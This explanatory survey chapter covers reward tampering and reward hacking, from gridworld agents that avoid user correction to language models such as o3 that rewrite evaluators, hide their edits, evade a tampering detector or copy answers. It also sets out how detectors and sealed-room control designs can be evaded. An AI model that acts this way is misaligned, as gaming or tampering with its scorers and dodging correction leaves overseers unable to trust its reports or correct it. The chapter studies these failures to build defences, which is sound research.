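An agent that always follows whichever reward function is currently in place may undo its own work. If the function first rewards rocks and later diamonds, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out. This is called time-inconsistency. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes two ways for the agent to predict the future when this can happen. The agent can predict what will happen if it adopts a policy now and something later changes that policy, or it can predict as though the policy will never change.

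The 2021 paper calls the corresponding agents TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. Both judge plans by the present reward function, but they differ in how they treat a user who wants to correct it.

Everitt and colleagues show this in a version of the grid where the initial reward function is wrong, giving plus one for rocks and minus one for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the values itself. With one diamond and three rocks again, the results are:

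| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | makes both kinds of object count as plus one and brings in everything | 4 | −2 |
| TI-considering | avoids the user and the tiles and brings in the rocks | 3 | −3 |
| TI-ignoring | passes the user, is corrected and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent gets the worst result, even though it never changes the value of anything. It predicts that it would fetch the diamond if the user corrected it, and its present reward function scores that at −1. It therefore avoids the user, which is itself a form of tampering, and fetches the rocks for a score of 3.

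The TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will keep collecting rocks whatever the user does, so it expects to lose no reward from the correction. But it also has no reason to look for the user, so it would not get the correction if its shortest path to the rocks did not pass them.

The same indifference looked like a danger in 2016. An ignorant agent gives the same value to plans that damage its own circuits and plans that don't, so it may cripple itself without any motive. Its indifference allows both corrections by the user and accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the designer to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that people can change it. Being able to change it seems more important for machines whose first reward function is likely to be wrong.

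The learning algorithm may determine whether an agent accounts for later changes, even if the designer has not made that choice. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, so it may ignore later changes. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

Neither kind of agent is reliable if the reward function has other uses in the world. If people or other machines can read the function, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also give no clue about how the world will develop, or the agent may change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

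### Reward functions that people are still teaching

Designers often train a reward function on people's feedback and keep updating it, so the present function is only their latest estimate of what people want. As Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016, a realistic agent would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A TI-ignoring agent accepts the updates, but it can't prepare for them.

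One answer is to make the learning process uninfluenceable, so that the reward function it is expected to arrive at is the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In one, direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent cannot change this fact, so it gains only by finding out what the function is.

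Suppose an agent thinks a user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. It scores 1 for fetching the right object and −1 for the wrong one, so a guess is worth 0 on average. If the user answers correctly nine times out of ten when not pressured, asking first is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If the agent pressures the user into answering "rocks" whichever object they want, the agent learns nothing from the answer. It still thinks the two objects are equally likely, so this plan is also worth 0.

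This protection depends on the agent's model of how feedback is produced. If the model leaves out the effect of pressure, the forced answer would make the agent 90 percent confident that the user wants rocks. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't correct the model from experience, and the designer has to supply a good one. In the 2017 counterexample to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot misread a person's choice of room for a similar reason.

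Direct learning also gives the agent a strong motive to get information, worth 0.8 in this example. This motive usually helps, since the agent goes to the user as soon as it can. But it could also lead a capable agent to interrogate the user by force.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, applies the idea to reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward, while an agent that optimises the state of the world needs a hand-written utility function. Their agent instead uses the reward it observes to infer an unknown true utility function, and tries to maximise it. According to Opryshko and colleagues, it chooses actions that avoid altering its beliefs about how the reward is produced. However, removing the motive for tampering doesn't make the inference correct. The CR agent of 2017 also treated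 reward as evidence, and it could still settle in a corrupt room because its beliefs happened to favour that room.

The other way to make learning uninfluenceable is with a counterfactual reward function. The designer picks a safe policy that interferes with the user as little as possible. The agent then works out which reward function the user would have given it under that policy, and optimises this function while following a different policy. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that knows how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it fetches the diamond even if it hasn't met the user.

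This agent can learn from experience how updates happen, so the designer doesn't have to specify a model of feedback. But it may disregard a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For instance, if the safe policy never damages the furniture, the user would have had no reason to add a penalty for damaging it.

Both designs can require a lot of computation, and it is easy to build the wrong agent by mistake. A programmer might have the agent estimate the intended function from the feedback so far and use that estimate to score future plans. This produces a TI-ignoring agent rather than a direct learner, which must also account for what it would learn while carrying out each plan. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs in an agent that plans for new feedback but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong,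 the user can then switch the learning off without the agent resisting, and the present function stays in force.

An agent that learns people's preferences may also influence them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe an observation-utility agent that might drug people to make its job easier. Treating people's preferences as the true goal protects those preferences from the agent only if the design also specifies whether the ones from before or after the drug count.

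### When the sensors are wrong

Judging plans by the present reward function does not stop an agent from falsifying its inputs. An agent that plans to tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens will predict an image full of diamonds, and the unaltered function will give that image a high score. In another version of the grid by Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add a fake diamond to any of them. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area.

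A reward function that depends on the agent's whole history could withhold reward after the agent visits the place where it picks up fakes. In that grid, it could reward only one route, one tile up and then to the right. This works in principle whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who knows the right steps could program them directly.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the agent's beliefs about the world. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cared about how they were, which he judged from his mental model rather than from what he could see. A film on television would change what he saw and heard but not his view of the dogs, because he knew it was make-believe.

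An agent can do something similar in two stages. From its history of actions and observations $h$, it first finds the most probable model of its environment, $q$. The model contains hidden variables $z$, such as whether a floor is clean. The agent then averages over their possible values:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0. After the robot cleans, its model gives a 0.95 probability that the floor is clean, so the utility is 0.95. If the robot instead holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the camera image shows a perfectly clean floor, but the model takes into account that the robot put the photograph there. The probability stays at, say, 0.10, and so does the utility. The robot might still try the photograph once to see how it works. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard's later account, allows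 that an agent might do the same with the delusion box.

A model-based utility function is difficult to define because the designer has to do so before the agent has learned its model. For chess, the designer can program the complete model in advance. Hibbard considers such a utility function impossible for an environment about which nobody knows anything. In the physical world, which lies between these cases, the designer can describe people, buildings or pollution levels in words, pictures or numbers, and the agent looks for matching structures in its model. If it finds none, it fails or has to keep looking. Hibbard supports the proposal with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

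Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent stores a belief as a set of numbers whose meaning depends on its model. One model might write "probably state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from the first model to the second but keeps the same reward function, the function will start to reward the opposite of what it did before. A TI-considering agent, unlike a TI-ignoring one, therefore has a reason to keep its model as it is, which could make it resist further training.

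The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may score highly by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets. And the model must contain the relevant facts. A model trained to predict observations will keep track of the real diamonds if the fakes may come off, since the real ones would then be visible again. If no future observation could reveal the difference between real and fake diamonds, training does not push the model to represent it.

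Using the notation from the earlier diagram, with $O_2$ for what the reward function observes and $B_2$ for the agent's belief, the designs have these effects:

| Design | Causal path it removes | Incentive it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Present function, TI-considering | $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ | to preserve the function, through $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ |
| Present function, TI-ignoring | every path through $\Theta_2$ | to falsify observations |
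| Direct learning | paths from the user's feedback to the reward that bypass the agent's own later actions | to get more informative feedback, by any means |
| Counterfactual function | paths from the implemented function to the reward that bypass the agent's own later actions | to learn more about the counterfactual function, by any means |
| Belief-based reward | $A_1 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | to reach beliefs that the function misreads |

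With belief-based reward, observations still affect the reward through $O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2$, so the design works only if the agent's beliefs account for what it has done to its sensors. This design can be combined with a TI-ignoring use of the present reward function. Under the assumptions above, the resulting agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering.

### What it takes to build such an agent

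The agent has to be able to apply its reward function to situations that haven't happened. This is simple when the function is a short program that the agent can run, but not when the reward comes from a person or from equipment whose workings the agent can't inspect. In REALab, for example, a register holds a single number, the feedback for one step, and the agent can't learn from it how the feedback provider would score the many other states a plan might lead to. A designer could train a reward model on the readings and let the agent use that, but once the agent has knocked a block out of place, the model would learn from false readings.

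The agent also needs good predictions. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter thought in their article that most model-based learners would be fairly easy to convert, and that learners without a model of the world might be harder. Opryshko and colleagues found a way in 2026 to apply the idea to learners that choose actions from value estimates. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), judges what the agent is about to learn instead of what it is about to do. Such learners store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, and MCVL checks new experiences before they go into storage:

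1. If the observed reward is close to what the agent's reward model predicts, the experience goes in.
2. Otherwise, the program trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores their behaviour with the agent's present reward model and value estimates.
4. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

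In the grid where a switch sets the reward for rocks to 10, a copy of the agent that trains on this reward learns to fetch rocks. The present reward model still scores rocks at −1, so the program discards the experience, and the agent never learns that using the switch increases its reward. Checking the effect of one training update was not enough, because by the time the agent's behaviour had changed, its value estimates already favoured the new behaviour.

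MCVL agents did about as well on the true task as agents trained on the true reward, in all four grids and with all three simulated robots. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. The checks made training the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

The method has a considerable advantage because it starts from data with little or no tampering. For the grids, the researchers collected these data in versions of the world without the switch or its equivalent. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the false rewards. In one grid where the researchers varied the amount of initial training, agents with none did no better than ordinary learners. In nearly all the experiments, the program also used the true rules of the world to simulate the two copies. One simple grid was the only experiment in which the researchers showed that a learned model was enough.

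A cruder method worked surprisingly well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training, dropped the checks, and let the agent learn from the frozen model's scores. In five of the seven tasks, this agent also matched the one trained on the true reward, so judging by an early reward function was enough in those tasks. It failed badly in a grid where the frozen model had not captured the true reward. In one of ten runs with one of the robots, the agent found errors in the frozen model and drove the predicted return far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed. The agent in that run was gaming the reward function, which nobody had altered.

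The evidence on falsified inputs is weaker. In a grid where the agent waters tomatoes, stepping on a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented this only when the researchers gave it a model that tracks the real state of the tomatoes. That supports Hibbard's view that a correct model of the world protects an agent from false observations, but the agent didn't have to learn the model, and learning it is the difficult part of his proposal.

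Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates of the true return are never off by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can lower the true return of the predicted policy by at most $2\epsilon$. This bound is useful only if the present reward function is nearly right. In the boat race, an agent whose reward model had already learned to value the targets in the lagoon would keep accepting experiences that taught it to circle there.

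## Penalising detected tampering and locking the channel

The remedies so far change what the agent learns from or how it plans. An engineer who wants to keep an ordinary learner can take a more direct approach, either punishing tampering whenever a detector recognises it or putting the reward channel where the agent can't reach it. Punishment failed badly in REALab. Locking the channel works well when the scorer is a computer program, but much less well when it is a person.

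### The REALab detector

Uesato and colleagues built their detector from agents they had already trained. They collected episodes from standard agents, which usually tampered, and from non-embedded agents, which rarely did. They then trained a neural network on the labelled episodes to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that an agent is tampering. A new standard agent learned the Unlock Door task with the feedback

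$$\delta = r - \lambda \hat p$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty passes through the same register as the reward, so an agent that has displaced the blocks can cancel the penalty. The researchers therefore also ended the episode as soon as $\hat p$ exceeded 0.5, which cut off the inflated readings.

In advance checks on a standard agent that the researchers had kept out of its training data, the detector missed none of the episodes with tampering. It flagged 98 percent of that agent's episodes. Standard agents tampered in 78 percent of episodes on average, so some of the flags may have been false alarms. The researchers also added the detector to a non-embedded agent, which receives its rewards directly. The detector ended 0 percent of that agent's episodes early, but the penalty made the agent more careful around the blocks.

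| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Non-embedded | 6% | 14.8 |
| Non-embedded with detector | 2% | 14.4 |

When rewards came through registers, the detector did not reduce tampering. The agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, compared with 78 percent for the standard agent, a difference well within the variation between the standard agent's runs. In 46 percent of all episodes it tampered without triggering a termination, so the detector missed more than half of the episodes with tampering. The agent took longer than the standard one to reach this rate because it first had to find a way past the detector. The detector often failed to recognise the agent's new technique of moving both blocks a little at a time, probably because it had learned from agents that usually carried a single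 block to a new place.

### Why training finds the gaps

A rough calculation shows how accurate a detector would have to be. Suppose honest work earns an observed return of $H$, undetected tampering earns $KH$, and an episode that the detector ends earns nothing. If the detector catches tampering with probability $q$, tampering pays better than honest work whenever

$$(1-q)K > 1$$

With $K = 300$, roughly the figure for standard agents in Unlock Door, the detector would have to catch more than 99.6 percent of tampering to make honest work the better choice. Moving the blocks slowly probably earns less than that, but even with $K = 10$ the detector would have to catch 90 percent, and it caught only about 45 percent.

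The catch rate also falls during training. The agent tries many variations on tampering, and the learning algorithm reinforces the ones the detector misses because they earn much more reward. A detector's accuracy on agents that never trained against it therefore poorly predicts how well it will work as a penalty. The agent that got past a learned veto in Road Runner found the veto's gap in much the same way. Training put no such pressure on the non-embedded agent, because moving the blocks gained it nothing.

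Retraining the detector on episodes of the new technique would presumably help until the agent found another. Uesato and colleagues accept that a detector that never missed tampering should be enough, but any gap in detection leaves the incentive to tamper in place. They recommend combining detection with a method that removes the incentive, such as decoupled approval. The non-embedded agent's results suggest that a penalty can also reduce accidental tampering, which decoupling does not discourage.

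### Using a detector only to decide on deployment

Designers can also keep the detector out of training and use it to decide whether to release the finished agent. Training then does not favour tampering that the detector misses over tampering it catches. Even the detector that failed as a penalty could have been used this way, since it still caught the final agent tampering in 38 percent of all episodes, which is ample reason not to deploy the agent.

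A detector used to penalise tampering can't safely also be used to check whether the penalty has worked. Uesato and colleagues describe a case in which an agent tampers detectably early in training and later learns to tamper without being detected. Its designers would see detections fall to zero and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

A milder version of the problem can arise even if the detector never affects the reward. Suppose the detector passes one tampering agent in twenty, and the designers respond to each rejection by training a new agent from scratch. If every agent tampers and the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 20 agents passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. The designers therefore need to change the training method after a rejection instead of only training another agent.

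A check before deployment can also be more expensive than one that runs at every step. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and is rewarded for net profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, and the AI makes subtle changes to the program that calculates the profit. The firm could discover this by selling everything, since assets worth a million dollars on paper might sell for ten dollars. But doing this often would be costly, so the firm may lose a great deal before it finds out.

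### Separating permissions

Locking the channel aims to make tampering impossible, so the agent's incentives matter less. In the causal diagram for the rocks and diamonds, it removes the arrow from the agent's action to the reward program. Kumar and colleagues compare this to computer security and think that in many current uses of reinforcement learning, the agent cannot reach the feedback. Robotics laboratories, for example, often keep the computers that calculate rewards physically separate from the robot's workspace.

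The separation is harder to maintain for an agent that writes and runs code, because its scorer is often a file in the folder it works in. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's permissions so that it can read and change only what its task requires. It may edit the training program but not the evaluator, and read the training data but not the test data. A process outside the agent's reach computes a trusted reference score from a clean copy of the evaluator, so the agent's own copy doesn't determine its score.

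In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of each of these protections. Their agents are language models that try to improve a machine-learning program by editing its files. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. An agent can inflate its score by changing the evaluator, which is reward tampering, or by reading the test data during training. The second is closer to gaming, since the evaluator still works as written but the trained program has already seen the answers.

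For the worst case, they wrote scripted attacks that try both routes, and ran 120 episodes under each set of defences for each language model:

| Defence | Attacks on the evaluator that succeed | Attempts to use test data that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each defence alone closed one route but left the other open, so the attack still succeeded in every episode. Results were identical for the two language models, as expected for scripted attacks.

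The models also worked without a script, using a prompt that asked them to improve the score and did not mention tampering. They tried to change the evaluator in about 50 percent of episodes and never tried to read the test data. Without a locked evaluator, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, and the reported scores were often well above the trusted ones. No episode ended with a compromised score when the evaluator was locked. The lock ignores the agent's version of the evaluator when computing the score, so it removes the benefit of an edit without changing the agent's inclination to make one.

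The 50 percent figure counts any change to the evaluation program as an attempt, whatever the reason. It also combines equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs, so it would be the same if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion), are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment shows that such edits can be common without encouragement, but not how often a current model would make them.

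Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of these episodes by 25 to 31 percent, mainly because the agents triggered many evaluations and each needed a trusted check. With a control agent that changed nothing, both defences together added only about 2 percent, and no control run was wrongly flagged for tampering. The reported and trusted scores differed in 11 of 240 unprotected control episodes, but Atinafu and Cohen classed these as inconclusive because nobody had altered the evaluator or read the test data.

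A lock on the reward channel stops only the kinds of tampering its designers anticipated. The system that records and blocks file access can miss a read made by a separate program that the agent starts, and the benchmark doesn't cover agents that break out of the operating system or corrupt the training data.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, took isolation much further. They designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), whose computer shares a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and all remaining rewards in that episode are zero. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's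 reward.

Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to seize control of a company on its behalf. The operator can't begin until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are settled, so BoMAI gains nothing from the plan. This argument depends on both the room and the limit to one episode. Without the room, the agent could recruit somebody outside to interfere with its reward before the episode ended. If it weren't limited to one episode, it could send the operator out to prepare higher rewards for later ones.

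In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. The computer is in the concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but can't open the machine. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think this is much less dangerous for the operator than coal mining, and that a nation or a large company could easily afford to build it.

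Even so, the room doesn't rule out tampering, because the agent has to learn how its reward arises. After an episode, the reward is a number in a memory cell. The agent might suspect that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the cell. If nobody has ever altered the cell, past experience can't rule this out, just as it couldn't in Michael Cohen's later thought experiment about the magic box. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram of the real set-up can be free of bad incentives even if the agent's own model of it is not.

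BoMAI is designed to give little initial weight to world models in which the reward depends on what an episode's actions cause outside. It plans each episode with the most probable model. Before it sees any evidence, it gives each model a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells the model may use to work out events within an episode and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Memory use between episodes is unlimited. A model that ties reward to outside events has to work out those events before it can give the reward, which should take extra memory. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight it would have without them.

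### The guarantee and what it assumes

A model is benign, in their terms, if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions have caused. The main safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\bigl[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\bigr] = 1$$

So the designers can make the probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough $\beta$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, comes to do at least as well as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes but less and less often. The results depend on these assumptions:

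1. The real world and the mentor's real policy are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory within an episode than the true model does.
3. No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
4. Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The fourth is reasonable for a machine behind concrete, but it means the theorem assumes the hardware is secure.

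The evidence for the second assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median on each. Larger tasks tended to have larger networks. The network for a pendulum task with 3 state variables had a layer of only 8 units, while the one for a difficult walking task with 24 variables had a layer of 1,600. However, the network for an easier walking task with the same 24 variables had a layer of 400, and a programmer may choose a wide layer for reasons unrelated to the task's size. The right test would compare a world with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

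The guarantee also doesn't specify how many episodes BoMAI needs before it plans only with benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door brings no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This is plausible, particularly if the mentor demonstrates it early on, but they don't prove it.

### When the scorer is a person or the task is outside

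The sealed room isolates the agent from the outside world but puts it with the person who rewards it, so BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a faulty answer later and try again. In the next episode, people could ask for the best argument that a proposal will fail, and so become better judges. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think this threat would be weak, since the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

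BoMAI is useful only if people act on what it tells them, but this defence also leaves it with no incentive to give advice that turns out well. If it recommends a medical treatment that looks good to the operator but harms patients, the harm comes too late to affect its reward.

The 2021 paper proposes two variants that should favour correct answers. In the first, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in the same room, in the hope that an intelligent opponent will expose false arguments. The second rewards the agent for how well the operator predicts events. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability for some event, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happened. Misleading the operator would therefore tend to lower the agent's score. The agent also predicts the record of outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect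 it, so the agent has no reason to rig the events. Both variants still need the room, because without it a debater could try to take over the debate, and the agent in the second variant could replace the operator with a better forecaster.

A personal assistant can influence its user's ratings through the messages it has to send, so no set of permissions can separate it from the user in the way that a lock separates a coding agent from its evaluator.

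Isolation is also hard to apply to tasks in the outside world. BoMAI gets its reward before the door opens, so the operator has to judge a business plan by how promising it looks, as a MONA supervisor judges a single step. To reward the plan by its actual profits, the designers would have to keep the episode running while people carried it out, and the agent would again have a reason to influence whatever determines the reported profits. An AI that manages an economy can't work in isolation, because its policies affect the people who run and answer the surveys that determine its reward.

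## Language models that alter their own scorers

A language model that writes code is easier to isolate from its scorer, which is usually another program. But developers sometimes leave the scorer, or something it depends on, where the model can edit it, and several models have made such edits.

### How a language model gets its reward

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it with reinforcement learning. For a coding task, the model writes a program, and a grading script runs it against tests and returns a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For a task with no mechanical check, such as giving advice, the reward may come from a reward model trained to predict how people would rate the answer. The reward channel consists of the tests, the grading script, the reward model and everything they rely on, such as the clock that times a program.

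Developers tend to call any cheating in this setting "reward hacking", a label that covers both gaming and tampering. A model is gaming if it writes a program to recognise the test cases and print the expected answers, or if it looks up the answers on the internet, because the tests still work as designed. A model that rewrites the tests is tampering with the reward function, and one that ticks off unfinished jobs on a checklist that the grader reads is tampering with the function's input.

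Many of the reported cases also come from evaluations of trained models, which do not learn from their scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the research organisation METR on its tests of advanced models, notes that the models receive no reward for their scores in these tests. Altering the scorer therefore can't raise a model's reward. METR treats such tampering as evidence that the model learned to cheat during training, when cheating did raise its reward.

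### From flattery to editing the reward code

An early demonstration came from experiments by Carson Denison and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes. They put language models through a series of training environments, each offering a worse way to cheat than the one before:

1. At the start, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. This is gaming.
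2. In a later environment, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. This is tampering with the input.
3. At the end, it had access to a version of its own training code and could edit the part that calculated its reward. The researchers never trained the model in this last environment.

The trained model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and in seven of them it also altered a file to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempts in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference.

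The researchers then retrained the model not to flatter users. It tampered much less often afterwards, but still more often than the model that had never learned to cheat. Adding standard harmlessness training to the series made no significant difference.

The agents in REALab tampered because tampering had raised their reward, but this model had never been rewarded for editing the code, so it must have generalised from milder forms of cheating. However, the set-up was very artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models they were in training, and gave them a hidden scratchpad to plan in. Anthropic did not claim that the models it was then selling would do the same in realistic conditions.

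### When rewriting the tests pays

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied models that did receive reward for tampering. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this. Training went through three phases:

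1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers included a new test function. But it contained real tests, and the models' own programs usually failed them.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they replaced the tests with lines that print a message and can't fail. This soon dominated the training.

Both models followed this pattern in all five runs. By the end, Phi-4-mini was tampering on 99.9 percent of the test problems and Llama on 78.9 percent. When Wu and Tang took away the access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 percent of the problems, while a copy that had never had access during training solved 15.2 percent.

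The learning algorithm helps to explain why the models went back to the tests. It was GRPO, a policy gradient method that generates a group of answers to the same problem and strengthens each one according to how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Wu and Tang used groups of 16. Suppose every program compiles, the problem is too hard for any honest answer to pass, and one answer replaces the tests. That answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 3.9. If eight honest answers also pass, the tampering answer's advantage drops to 0.9 and each of the eight gets the same, so honest solving receives eight times as much total reinforcement as tampering.

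The experiments support this. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models went back to tampering sooner.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the model may not have been trying to cheat. If it had been, it would have had little reason to write tests that its own program fails. Language models often write tests along with their code, so these early rewrites could have come from that habit and affected the reward channel by accident, much as REALab's agents bumped into the blocks. Training would then only have had to find a version that earned reward.

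### Cheating in evaluations

Researchers in both experiments deliberately gave the models a chance to interfere with their scoring. METR found similar behaviour in ordinary tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated for comparison. This was gaming, but o3 also tampered with the scorer's input by disabling a step needed to measure the running time. In another task, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

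An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that possibility. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different. These figures include both tampering and gaming. METR thinks they may be much too low, because its two detection methods missed different cases when it compared them on another model.

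The boat in CoastRunners had no way of knowing what a race is for. This excuse doesn't work for o3. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference, though. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reproduces METR's figures for one task:

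| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions in the table came close to solving the problem. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so a difference of ten percentage points is just two runs, too few to show that asking for intended methods made matters worse. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

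Most of the newer cases in Rogero's survey are gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. Locking the evaluator, as in the RewardHackingAgents experiments, would not have helped in either case, because a scorer can work as written and still give full marks for a copied answer.

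Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the studies he cites found that they generally do, though each found one company's models to be an exception. Another study found the opposite.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Even if no reward was at stake in the evaluation, this resembles Cohen's prediction that a capable agent will look for information about where its reward comes from.

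### The gridworlds, old and new

Real coding tasks rarely come with a precise measure of true reward. The AI Safety Gridworlds do. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, presented a set of small grids in which the agent sees one reward and the researchers keep a second, hidden score for what they actually want. Three of the grids bear directly on corrupted reward:

- In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. It can earn as much by stepping on and off one tile as by going round the track. This is gaming.
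- In tomato watering, which Opryshko and colleagues later reused, the agent can raise its reward by stepping into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. This is tampering with the input.
- In the absent supervisor grid, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. The designers want the agent to take the long way round every time. An agent that takes the shortcut when the supervisor is away is gaming, since it has done nothing to remove the supervisor.

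Leike and colleagues trained two standard learners on the grids for a million steps each. Both became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this, and they accept that the test can seem unfair, because the agent cannot tell from the reward whether the bucket is a trick or, say, a switch for a sprinkler.

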